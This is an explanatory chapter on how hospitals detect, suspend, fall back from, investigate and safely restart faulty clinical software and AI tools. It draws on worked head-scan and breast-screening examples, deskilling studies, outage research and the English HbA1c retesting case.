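Suppose the hospital in the head-scan case is well prepared, with an inventory, a duty officer, a radiologist on call at home, and a control chart that updates whenever a radiologist confirms a bleed. The scanner's manufacturer installs the update at eight on Monday morning. By ten on Tuesday evening, radiologists have confirmed eight bleeds since the update, the software has missed three of the last five, and the total on the chart has passed 3.

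One radiologist is on duty, and 16 unflagged head scans are waiting. At the current miss rate, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of them shows a bleed.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Monitoring system | Pages the duty officer and puts a warning on the radiologist's screen |
| 22:05 | Night radiologist | Starts to look through the 16 waiting scans, only for bleeding |
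| 22:05 | Duty officer | Calls the radiologist at home and the IT engineer on call |
| 22:15 | Duty officer | Opens the inventory entry, finds the stop instructions and sees that the scanner version has changed |
| 22:30 | Radiologist at home | Begins to look at every new head scan within ten minutes of its arrival |
| 22:35 | IT engineer, on the duty officer's order | Disconnects the software from the list, but keeps the installed version and its logs |
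| 22:40 | Scanner technologist | Sends an old scan with a known bleed through under a test number, and confirms that it stays where it is |
| 22:45 | Scanner technologist | Checks that every scan in the scanner's log is on the list |
| 22:50 | Duty officer | Tells the emergency department, the head of radiology and the provider, and records the decision |

The duty officer could have stopped the software at 22:00 but had good reason to wait. The software was still finding about three bleeds in five, and without it those patients would have joined the ordinary queue with the ones it missed. By 22:30 the night radiologist had looked through the waiting scans and a colleague was watching the new ones, so no patient's wait depended on a flag, and the software could be switched off without making anyone wait longer. If the software had been losing patients from the list instead of missing bleeds,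 every minute it ran would have added to the danger, and the night radiologist should have stopped it at once.

Nobody knows yet that the update is the cause, but the duty officer suspects it from the inventory, and that suspicion is enough to pass on to the provider and the scanner's manufacturer. At eight the next morning, the head of radiology takes charge, postpones the update to the second scanner and convenes the committee. About three extra patients have waited too long since Monday, compared with about 52 in the original version of the case.

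The plan could still go wrong at several points. If the radiologist at home did not answer, the duty officer could send new emergency patients to the second scanner, where the software has shown no rise in misses, and leave the software running there. If no one could reach the engineer, the two radiologists could set their own screens to show scans in order of arrival, so that the software would still be running but would no longer determine which scan they opened next.

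## Can staff take over, and when would stopping do more harm?

The duty officer in the head-scan case could switch the software off because two radiologists were ready to search the scans themselves. Both read head scans every day, and only 16 scans were waiting. The decision would be much harder with other tools, because the staff might be out of practice or too few, and the old way of working might miss more than the faulty software does.

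### Why taking over is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains much of the difficulty of taking over from a machine. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then depend on people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge cites research in which nobody could pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the machine stops. The job also needs more skill than normal at that point, because something has usually gone wrong.

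Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training. A hospital setting its budget is likely to do the opposite, because a training day on working without a tool is easy to cut when the tool hasn't failed in three years.

People can also lose track of a situation without losing any skill. Endsley and Kiris showed this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). In their experiment, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions stayed more aware. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness mostly to people receiving answers instead of working them out.

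How much staff need to know before taking over depends on the task. A radiologist who takes over the head-scan list needs little background, because each scan contains what a reader needs to spot a bleed. A nurse who takes over from a program that has adjusted a patient's insulin all night must know what it gave, when, and how the patient responded. The hospital should make sure in advance that the program displays this history so the nurse can read it quickly.

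Automation bias is a different problem, because staff who accept a tool's output too readily may see no need to take over. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, distinguish this bias from complacency, where people assume a system is running smoothly and stop checking. They think experts are no better protected from complacency than amateurs. They also cite a 2023 trial in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but automation bias played a part in nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using it. The clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out whether its staff would manage without a tool just by asking them.

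### Do clinicians lose their skill?

The best-known evidence on deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine has been doing the work, comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

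Before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The drop was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss, because the study had no randomised comparison between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned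 against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

The results with the software switched on add to the doubt, because the doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any software. If the software helps and only unaided skill had declined, the aided figure should have stayed at the old level or risen. Either the patients had changed, or the software did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed between the two periods.

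The doctors probably had not forgotten how to do the work, either. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung procedures, defines deskilling as a loss of competence caused by less independent practice. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the skill might return quickly once doctors knew that the software was gone for good.

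A later trial gives this idea some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
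|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary.

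The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a decline.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in detection in rooms without the software. They studied a single centre over three years, where half of the examination rooms had it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The study excluded novices.

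Together these three studies give little reason to expect experienced doctors to lose much skill within a few years, but they all concern colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill in only one study, the Polish one. None of the three studies tested doctors on the first day after a tool was suddenly withdrawn, when a hospital would most need to know how well they perform.

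New doctors may be a bigger worry, since they might never acquire the skill. Participants in workshops held by Redrup Hill and colleagues pointed out that pathologists learn by looking at whole slides, and that software could leave trainees with only the flagged areas and the hardest cases. Bainbridge saw the same danger in industry, where the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and their successors would not have that experience.

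### What happens when software suddenly disappears

Unplanned outages show what hospitals are like without their software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already checking American hospitals' internet services every few hours to detect cyberattacks. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as displaying scans or monitoring unborn babies.

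Of the hospital services whose recovery the team timed through network scans, about 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Repairs were slow because somebody had to go to each computer. The study measured only networks, so it can't show whether any patients were harmed, but it does show that a program with no clinical purpose can disable many clinical programs.

A breakdown in Sweden gives better evidence about fallbacks, the ways of working while a system is off. In November 2017, three emergency departments in one county lost their shared patient-record system for 96 hours. The first 44 hours were for a planned update, but the new version then overloaded the servers. Staff had asked for a full-scale test beforehand, but the organisation had refused, mainly for lack of resources. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms were studying workload there at the time, and they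 reported on the breakdown in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019).

| Hospital | How staff kept track of patients | Extra staff | Median stay, normally and during the outage | Patients per bed, normally and during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared digital list | A full team | 3 h 56 min, 4 h 15 min | 0.42, 0.48 |
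| Norrköping | No replacement | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min, 4 h 50 min | 0.71, 1.59 |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor for triage in the daytime | 2 h 47 min, 2 h 51 min | 0.45, 0.47 |

Norrköping, the only department with no substitute for the electronic list, fared by far the worst. The breakdown left its staff too busy to collect the workload ratings the study needed. Three departments are too few to prove that the fallback made the difference, and Motala's is small enough for staff to see most patients at a glance. But a whiteboard is cheap enough that a hospital hardly needs stronger evidence to buy one.

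While staff at Motala used the fallback during the outage, 41% of their ratings indicated a high workload, compared with 23% normally. Patients moved through at the usual speed because staff worked harder, which they may not be able to keep up for weeks.

Other studies find more errors and delays, but they are hard to interpret. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019, *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*) compared the paper drug charts of 47 critical-care patients at King's College Hospital in London with their electronic prescriptions after an unscheduled outage. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, but could not compare this with the number on an ordinary day. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which patients exposed to record downtime spent 10% longer in the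 operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery.

A written plan doesn't guarantee that staff will follow it. A search of 80,381 American safety reports found 76 that clearly concerned electronic health record downtime, according to *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down* (Becker's Hospital Review). In 46% of these, the hospital either had no downtime procedure or did not follow the one it had. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff at an English teaching hospital that had lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance, but staff relied mostly on their own workarounds. It recorded no harm to patients.

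Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, provide the strongest evidence that patients can die when a hospital loses its software. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks to Medicare patients' records. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). If 30 in every 1,000 such patients would normally die (an invented figure), an attack would cause ten or eleven more deaths per 1,000 patients.

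The hospital had admitted these patients before it knew of the attack, so a change in who was admitted can't explain the deaths. An earlier manuscript of the study, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The effect was largest in the most severe attacks and among Black patients.

### How a planned suspension differs

A hospital that suspends one tool should cope much better than one hit by a cyberattack, which can take away test results, drug charts and scans all at once. If the hospital suspends the head-scan software, radiologists still have every image and lose only the software's ordering of their list. The hospital can also choose when to suspend a tool, warn the staff, and switch it back on if the fallback goes badly.

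*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its whole information system from 2:00 to 3:30 one morning for an upgrade. The hospital had told every department beforehand and kept emergency programs running for looking up records and prescribing. Staff issued 22 prescriptions during the shutdown, which took an average of about 19 minutes each to carry out. This was an easy test of whether staff could take over, because the shutdown was short, expected and at night.

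Suspending a tool because of an unforeseen risk falls between the two. Staff may have half an hour's warning, and they won't know how long the suspension will last. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts average downtime after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days, and a supplier might take longer than that to repair an AI model. Over such a period, the number of staff is likely to matter more than the loss of information, particularly if the hospital has used the tool to manage with fewer people.

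### How much harm stopping does

Breast screening is a good case for estimating the harm of stopping an AI system, because a large trial measured results with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, while two radiologists without it found 73.8%. The rest were found between screenings. Screening without AI therefore missed 67 more of every 1,000 cancers.

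Suppose a hospital that uses the AI suspects a fault that would raise the misses to 400. This number is invented. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real. If the hospital keeps using the AI, the expected number of misses is

195 × (1 − *p*) + 400 × *p* = 195 + 205*p*.

If the hospital stops and two radiologists read every mammogram, they miss 262 cancers. Stopping is better when 195 + 205*p* is greater than 262, that is, when *p* is above about 33%. A hospital that stopped on a 10% suspicion would expect to miss more cancers than one that carried on.

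But the figure of 262 assumes that the hospital still has enough radiologists. Interim results from the same trial, which ecancer cited in January 2026, showed that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists using it do 56 readings for every 100 they would do without it, so going back to reading without AI means 79% more readings. If the hospital has let radiologists go since adopting AI, those who remain will have to hurry, or some women's scans will be read by only one radiologist. The table shows how the decision changes as the fallback gets worse. All the figures in the first column except 262 are invented.

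| Cancers the fallback misses, per 1,000 | Stopping misses fewer when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 262 | 33% |
| 300 | 51% |
| 350 | 76% |
| 400 | never |

With a fallback that misses 350, the hospital should wait until it is about 76% sure of a fault, which will take longer. Suppose managers begin with a 5% suspicion and, as in the control chart for missed bleeds, update it by checking whether the AI caught each cancer that comes to light. Each miss about doubles the odds of a fault (400 ÷ 195), and each catch lowers them by about a quarter (600 ÷ 805). If the fault is real, managers need about 20 cancers on average to reach 33%, and about 37 to reach 76%. A service that learns of ten cancers a month would therefore keep the faulty AI running about seven weeks longer with the weak fallback. The real delay would probably be greater, because many missed cancers come to light only months later.

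The managers are right to keep the AI running during those seven weeks, given the fallback they have. Their mistake was letting the fallback decline. The duty to regain control therefore has to start before a fault appears, and it has to include keeping the fallback good enough to use.

In the head-scan case, the fallback was so poor that no amount of certainty would have justified using it until a radiologist at home agreed to look at each new scan.

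### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 195 may overstate the AI's benefit. Screening found more cancers in the AI group, and some of these may never have caused harm, but each one raises the percentage found. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were only 12% less common in that group, and chance could explain the difference. If the AI prevents 12% of the 262 misses, it still misses about 231. The hospital should then stop at a probability of about 19% with the good fallback, and about 70% with the fallback that misses 350.

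The size of the fault is also a guess, particularly if nobody foresaw it. With the good fallback and the original 195, a fault that raised the misses to 700 would justify stopping at a probability of only 13%. Managers can't measure *p* exactly, so the calculation is most useful for finding which assumption the decision depends on. If every plausible value of *p* gives the same answer, they don't need to agree on its value.

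A graded response also gives the hospital options between stopping and carrying on, such as closer checking and restricted use. For example, it could keep the AI and also have two radiologists read every mammogram. This would probably miss fewer cancers than either choice in the calculation, as long as the radiologists did not defer to the AI. But it needs as many radiologists as stopping the AI entirely, so it doesn't solve the problem for a hospital that is short of them.

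The stakes also depend on how long the hospital must wait to learn whether the AI is faulty, because it can reverse its decision once it knows. In a service with ten cancers a month and a good fallback, stopping a sound AI for two weeks would lead to about a third of an extra missed cancer on average, compared with about two-thirds for leaving a faulty one on. The choice therefore matters little if a test of the AI on old mammograms would settle the question by tomorrow, but it deserves much more thought if the answer will take three months.

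Finally, a total doesn't show who is harmed. If the fault affects only women scanned on one older machine, the average across all women might look tolerable while these women lose most of the benefit of screening. The hospital should stop using the AI for them even if the total favours keeping it. Stopping can also be unfair, as the deaths among Black patients in the ransomware study suggest, so the hospital should check who depends most on the tool before it decides.

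The law may not allow this kind of comparison, since the EU's coming duty to suspend has no explicit exception for a hospital whose fallback is worse. An American or English court could take the comparison into account, but it might also ask why the fallback had become so poor.

### Keeping the fallback ready

Hospitals can get some guidance from their plans for electronic record outages. *EHR Downtime* (2017), written by a task force of AMC PSO, a patient-safety organisation for American academic hospitals, gives guidelines based on published research and expert consensus. Hospitals are meant to accept, change or reject these according to their resources. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, an Austrian interview study, emphasises that hospitals need to test their downtime procedures and make clear who decides whether to go ahead.

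The obvious test is a drill in which the hospital switches the tool off for a shift, with extra staff standing by, and measures how long people take to get started, how many cases they handle and what they miss. The hospital can then use these results instead of guesses when it compares the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing. For example, a screening service that knows its radiologists currently miss 300 cancers in 1,000 without the AI can work out how strong the evidence of a fault must be to justify switching it off. Some drills should take place at night or at a weekend, since a drill on a weekday morning with every radiologist present will make the fallback look better than it is.

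Regular work without the tool should keep people in practice, although the evidence is mixed. The doctors in the Japanese study kept their skill when half the rooms had no software, but the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they also worked without it on many days. A service that reads 5% of its mammograms without AI will also miss three or four more of every 1,000 cancers. Practising on old mammograms with known results takes only staff time, and may be the better choice for a tool that clearly helps patients. But people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested, so they will probably do a little better than they would in routine work.

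Trainees need more than occasional practice. A hospital could have them read a set number of cases before they see any AI output, and continue to include simple cases in their work. This slows the work, and a department that bought the software to save time may resent it. Without this practice, though, the hospital may find in ten years that nobody under forty can do the job without the software.

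Reserve staffing is the most expensive measure. A hospital doesn't have to keep every post that a tool makes unnecessary, but it could refuse to cut posts faster than it can refill them. For example, it might keep enough radiologists to run breast screening without AI for a month if they postpone less urgent work, and contract with an outside reading service for anything longer. Linköping's extra team suggests that even a few people can help if they arrive quickly.

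Neighbouring hospitals may be able to help, depending on what has failed. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals near a ransomware attack took in most of the displaced patients, without a rise in deaths among their own patients. But the CrowdStrike update affected hundreds of hospitals on the same day. A fault in a widely used AI product could do the same, so a hospital that plans to send its mammograms to a neighbour should check that the neighbour doesn't use the same software. An outside reading service might also be short of radiologists if fifty hospitals call it on the same morning.

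All this costs money, and a small hospital can't do it for every tool. It should start with the tools whose loss would do the most harm within a day. If it can't afford a fallback for one of these, it should limit how much it depends on the tool, perhaps by using it for only some patients or keeping a second reader. It can review the limit once the tool has a longer record, but a good record does not make a fallback unnecessary, because people are most likely to forget how to work without the most reliable tools.

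### When there is no fallback

When staff cannot take over a faulty process, the hospital still has to compare it with the best available alternative, which may be stopping without a replacement. This can be acceptable if ordinary care continues. When the hospital at Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, no one calculated the scores by hand, but nurses and doctors went on examining patients as they had before the model existed. Even when stopping interrupts treatment, it can be less harmful than the fault. A centre with a machine that gives massive radiation overdoses must stop using it even if it has no other machine, because most patients can wait a few days or travel for treatment.

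The decision is hard when patients would be worse off without the service. For example, a remote screening service may have only one radiologist, who reads every mammogram with AI support, and no second reader available when the AI develops a fault. Even if screening then missed 400 of every 1,000 cancers, it would still find 600 that would go undetected by screening if the service closed.

The hospital can't be obliged to provide a fallback tonight if it has no means of doing so, but it still has to do what it can. The radiologist could read each mammogram before looking at the AI's result, and spend longer on those of the women at highest risk. The hospital could ask services in other regions to read some of the images, and postpone routine screening for low-risk women to free up time. It should also set a date to review the arrangement, because emergency measures with no end date easily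 become routine.

The committee should also have considered this when it approved the AI. A process that nobody can stop without serious harm needs a stronger case for approval than one with a ready alternative, and the committee should record why it accepted the dependence. It may have had a good reason. If the region could not recruit a second radiologist, the only alternative to screening with AI may have been no screening.

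Until the fault is repaired, the hospital should tell the women it screens that a clear result is less reliable than usual. The warning will worry some of them needlessly. But without it, a woman who finds a lump a month after a clear mammogram may assume it is harmless, when she is the person best placed to catch what the screening missed.

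## What must happen before the process is switched on again?

Stopping a faulty process protects future patients but does nothing for those already affected, some of whom the hospital can still help. If the head-scan software has been dropping patients from the list, radiologists may never have read some scans, and someone may be at home with an undetected bleed. If the software has only missed bleeds, radiologists have since read every scan. The hospital can't undo the delays, but it can check on the patients who waited and explain why.

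A search for such patients is called a look-back. English hospitals recently carried out a very large one after a laboratory machine led doctors to wrongly tell many people that they had diabetes.

### A look-back in English laboratories

The machine, Trinity Biotech's Premier Hb9210, measures HbA1c, which reflects a person's average blood sugar. A result of 48 millimoles per mole or more suggests diabetes, and 42 to 47 suggests prediabetes, a milder condition. In 2024 some of the machines read too high. According to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*, 16 hospital trusts used the machines, and at least 55,000 people needed another blood test. The machine is a measuring instrument, not an AI tool, but a hospital whose software had put wrong results into patients' records would face the same work of retesting them.

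The hospital would first have to work out when the fault occurred. Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals (BHRUT), a trust in north-east London, found two affected periods, January to March 2024 and August 2024 to January 2025. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust settled on 1 July to 22 November 2024. In *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), the MHRA, the British device regulator, advised hospitals to consider retesting people diagnosed since April 2024, when it received the first reports. If BHRUT had treated that date as the start of the fault, it would have missed its entire first period.

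A laboratory can find out when a fault like this began by charting the daily average of all patients' results, even if it draws the chart afterwards from old results. In an invented example, a laboratory tests 200 people a day, their results typically differ from the average by about 12, and the machine starts to read 3 too high. No single result looks strange, but chance moves the daily average by only about 0.85 (12 ÷ √200), so a rise of 3 stands out within a day or two. Few laboratories kept such a chart, according to Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), in which specialists involved in the case say that it would have revealed the fault months earlier.

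If the records don't show when the problem began, a hospital can use a cautious default from American laboratory rules. Under section 493.1282 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a laboratory whose control samples fail must evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. The review therefore starts from when the process was last known to work, which may be well before anyone noticed a problem.

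The next job is to list the exposed patients and decide whom to recheck first. *SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c* (Akinlade, 2025) sets out how BHRUT did this. The trust searched family doctors' records for new diabetes diagnoses and prioritised people with a result between 48 and 55 who had not had another test since 20 January 2025. A machine that reads slightly high can turn 46 into 49 but is unlikely to turn it into 70. According to BHRUT's *Retesting of some patients newly diagnosed with diabetes*, about 2,000 people were invited for retesting. If somebody did not respond to two attempts at contact, the trust told their doctor.

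This ranking uses the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, but a hospital also needs to consider how much harm the error could still do. A patient whose doctor increased their medication because of a false reading may be in more danger than one who received advice about diet. BHRUT left medication changes for family doctors to review. For the head-scan software, the hospital would start that same night with any unread scans, then look for patients who went home before a radiologist had read theirs.

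BHRUT's recheck had a weakness because its laboratory was apparently still using the same model of analyser. The trust had added quality checks, but in July 2025 the regulator warned that some laboratories' results might still be too high. In August, BHRUT (2025) told doctors not to diagnose diabetes from the test alone. Since the known error pushed results upwards, a retest below 48 was fairly convincing. A retest of 49 was much less convincing, but under the procedure the doctor would still continue treatment. A recheck should use a method that can't share the original fault, such as a different analyser or, for scans, a radiologist who hasn't seen the software's result.

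Even an accurate retest does not prove the first result wrong, because the patient's condition may have changed in the meantime. Vicky Davies, whom the BBC interviewed, assumed that her diabetes drug had caused her normal result in April 2025. BHRUT asked doctors to consider earlier results, medicines and changes in lifestyle before removing a diagnosis.

The same uncertainty applies to the best published figures, from Luton and Dunstable Hospital. It invited more than 11,000 people for a retest, and about 75% had one. According to Westgard QC, the first result was wrong by more than the method allows in 45% of those retested. Diagnoses changed from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients, and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%. If both percentages refer to everyone retested, about 3,500 people's diagnoses changed. If the 2,750 people who were not retested were similar, more than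 a thousand of them still have the wrong diagnosis. BHRUT gave priority only to people newly diagnosed with diabetes, so its retests would not have found people wrongly told that they had prediabetes.

### Correcting the record

A false diagnosis can keep affecting a patient after the machine is fixed, because other services act on it. BHRUT asked doctors to remove the diabetes code, add a note explaining the error, and tell the eye-screening service and the diabetes education programme. It also warned that removing a correct code could do serious harm, since a patient who has diabetes would stop receiving the checks they need.

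Section 493.1291(k) of the US federal rules requires a laboratory that finds an error in a reported result to promptly notify the person who ordered the test and, where applicable, whoever is using the result. The laboratory must also promptly issue a corrected report and keep copies of both the original and the correction. Without the original, a later doctor could not tell why a patient with normal blood sugar had received a diabetes drug.

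The rule doesn't require the laboratory to tell the patient. It also helps little in the head-scan case, because the software only gives each scan a position on a list and produces no result to correct. The hospital could add a note to each affected patient's record giving the time of the scan, the time of the reading and the reason for the delay. A doctor who later treats the patient for the effects of the bleed would then know how long the scan went unread.

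### What to tell patients

English law requires hospitals to tell patients about some incidents under Regulation 20, the duty of candour, which is reproduced in CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers*. The hospital must tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable after learning of a "notifiable safety incident". It must give a true account of everything it knows, explain what it will investigate, apologise, and offer support. It must then follow up in writing with the results.

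For an NHS trust, an incident qualifies if it was unintended or unexpected and a health professional reasonably believes that it has caused, or could cause, death, severe or moderate harm, or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days. The CQC, the care regulator, says in its guidance that the hospital need not be at fault and that the duty applies to incidents discovered through a recall. Near misses don't qualify, but the trust still has a general duty to be open with patients.

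Davies's experience shows how this can go wrong. A doctor told her in October 2024 that she had diabetes, six months after the first reports reached the regulator. She later took the maximum dose of metformin for four months, had stomach trouble and dizziness, and felt she never got a proper apology. Her doctor's practice said it had not known about the laboratory problem. Under the CQC's guidance, the organisation where an incident happened has to carry out the formal steps. A hospital that tests blood for family doctors therefore has to warn them early, or those doctors can't be open with their patients.

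The duty of candour may have had a limited effect on practice. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *A culture of candour and why it matters* reports that fewer than 100 of more than 100,000 recent health complaints mentioned it. This shows that few patients know about the duty, but not how often hospitals comply.

In the United States, doctors' ethical duty to disclose errors goes beyond this threshold. Under Opinion 8.6 of the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics, doctors involved in an error should disclose it and explain the actual or potential harm, even if the information will not change the patient's treatment. But the opinion applies to individual doctors, and it is hard to say which doctor was "involved" when software left a scan in the wrong place. Unless the hospital makes someone responsible for disclosure, each doctor may assume that another will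 do it.

It is much less clear whether a hospital should contact people who were exposed to a fault but seem unharmed. A letter may frighten them for no benefit, fill clinics with people who don't need an appointment, or lead some to stop treatment they need. But the hospital is the one judging them unharmed, and patients may have symptoms it doesn't know about. They may also feel deceived if they learn about the fault from a newspaper.

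The original head-scan case shows how the groups can differ. In the 30 days before the hospital stopped the software, 3,000 patients had a scan and 150 of them had a bleed. The software failed to flag about 60 of the bleeds, instead of the usual seven or eight. Nobody can tell which of those 60 patients would have waited anyway, so the hospital should contact them all. The 2,850 patients without a bleed lost nothing from the missed flags, so a public notice seems enough for them.

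A hospital could reasonably tell someone about a fault if they could act on the information or would have good reason to object to not having it. By this test, a woman whose mammogram a faulty AI read as clear should get a letter even if a second reading finds nothing, because she might otherwise ignore a lump. People may reasonably disagree about less serious cases, and a hospital could ask its patient representatives about these before it finds a fault.

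### Investigating without blaming the nearest clinician

Investigators need the preserved version of the head-scan software, its logs and settings, the original images and a record of what radiologists saw on their screens. They may also need physical materials. Trinity Biotech had kept samples of its calibrators, the reference materials that set its machine's scale. It tested the lots that had not expired, and all of them passed, according to Westgard QC's *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*. The results counted against faulty calibrators as the cause, which no one could have checked without the samples.

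The hospital also needs the supplier's data, because it sees only its own machine, while the supplier can compare failures across all its customers. The specialists who responded in Westgard QC warn that a contract may be less useful than expected when things go wrong, because the two sides can disagree about what counts as poor performance. A contract for the head-scan software could prevent some of these disagreements by stating a maximum miss rate, the cases on which to measure it, and the records the supplier must hand over if the rate is higher.

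"The clinician should have caught the error" is a poor finding for an investigation, even when it is true, because it applies to almost every failure and identifies nothing to change except the clinician's attention. Often it isn't true, as with the unflagged bleeds. A family doctor who receives an HbA1c result of 49 also has no way to know that it should have been 46.

Investigators can ask whether another competent person, with the same screen, workload and information, would probably have done the same. If so, the cause lies in the working conditions or the tool. If not, they may have found an individual lapse, such as ignoring a clear warning, but they still need to explain why the process depended on one person noticing it.

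Methods for investigating such failures are still developing. Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* describes a 2023–2024 project, with the CQC as a partner, on how organisations can learn from failures of autonomous systems. The University of York describes related work that simulates an investigation of a detailed fictional failure in health care. A hospital could run a small exercise like this in an afternoon. It could reveal gaps in the records before a patient's case depends on them, for example if staff can't find out which version of the software was running last Tuesday.

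### Conditions for a restart

Before it switches a process back on, the hospital should be able to show that:

- it knows the cause, or knows the limits within which the fault occurs
- the repaired process works on local cases, including those that failed
- it has worked on live cases without affecting care
- new triggers would reveal the same fault sooner
- someone outside the team that runs the tool has agreed to the restart

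The quickest test is to run the repaired head-scan software on the 150 scans with bleeds from the faulty month, including the 60 it failed to flag. The hospital should give the provider only some of these scans and keep the rest for its own test, because the provider may adjust the software until it handles the scans it has.

The hospital's choice of comparison also matters. According to Westgard QC, some laboratories had judged their HbA1c results against the average of other laboratories using the same method instead of against the international reference standard. If all the machines read high, each looks normal by that comparison. A hospital would make the same mistake if it accepted the repaired software because its results matched those from other hospitals' copies.

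Stored scans can't show how the software handles live work, such as two scans arriving at the same instant. To test this, the hospital needs a silent run (or shadow mode), in which the software processes real cases but its output doesn't reach the people giving care. El Arab and colleagues include such trials among the checks to make close to real use but before full activation. In the head-scan case, radiologists would look for bleeds without seeing the software's flags, and someone would later compare those flags with the radiologists' readings.

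The length of the run depends on what the hospital wants to rule out. For a hospital with five bleeds a day, the table gives the software's chance of passing at different true miss rates.

| Silent run | Misses allowed | Passes if it misses 5% | Passes if it misses 10% | Passes if it misses 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, 20 bleeds | 3 | 98% | 87% | 2% |
| 30 days, 150 bleeds | 10 | 87% | 11% | almost never |

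Four days are enough to show that the original fault has gone, but not that the software is as good as it used to be. Even after a month, the test would wrongly reject sound software about one time in eight. The hospital has to keep paying for a second reader during the test, so it might reasonably restart after a short run if it watches the software more closely for the next month, for example by lowering the threshold on its control chart.

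A silent run also can't show how people will behave once the flags return. Radiologists who have spent two weeks searching for bleeds may stop looking carefully at unflagged scans or no longer trust any flag. Restarting on weekday mornings first, when more staff are present, gives the hospital a chance to find out.

New triggers should cover both the known fault and the reason it lasted so long. For the head-scan software, the hospital could hold back scans from any scanner version it has not tested, and restore the weekly count of late bleeds. Section 493.1289 of the American rules requires laboratories to check whether their corrective actions worked and revise procedures to prevent a recurrence. Hospitals would do well to apply the same rule to all their software and set a date for the review.

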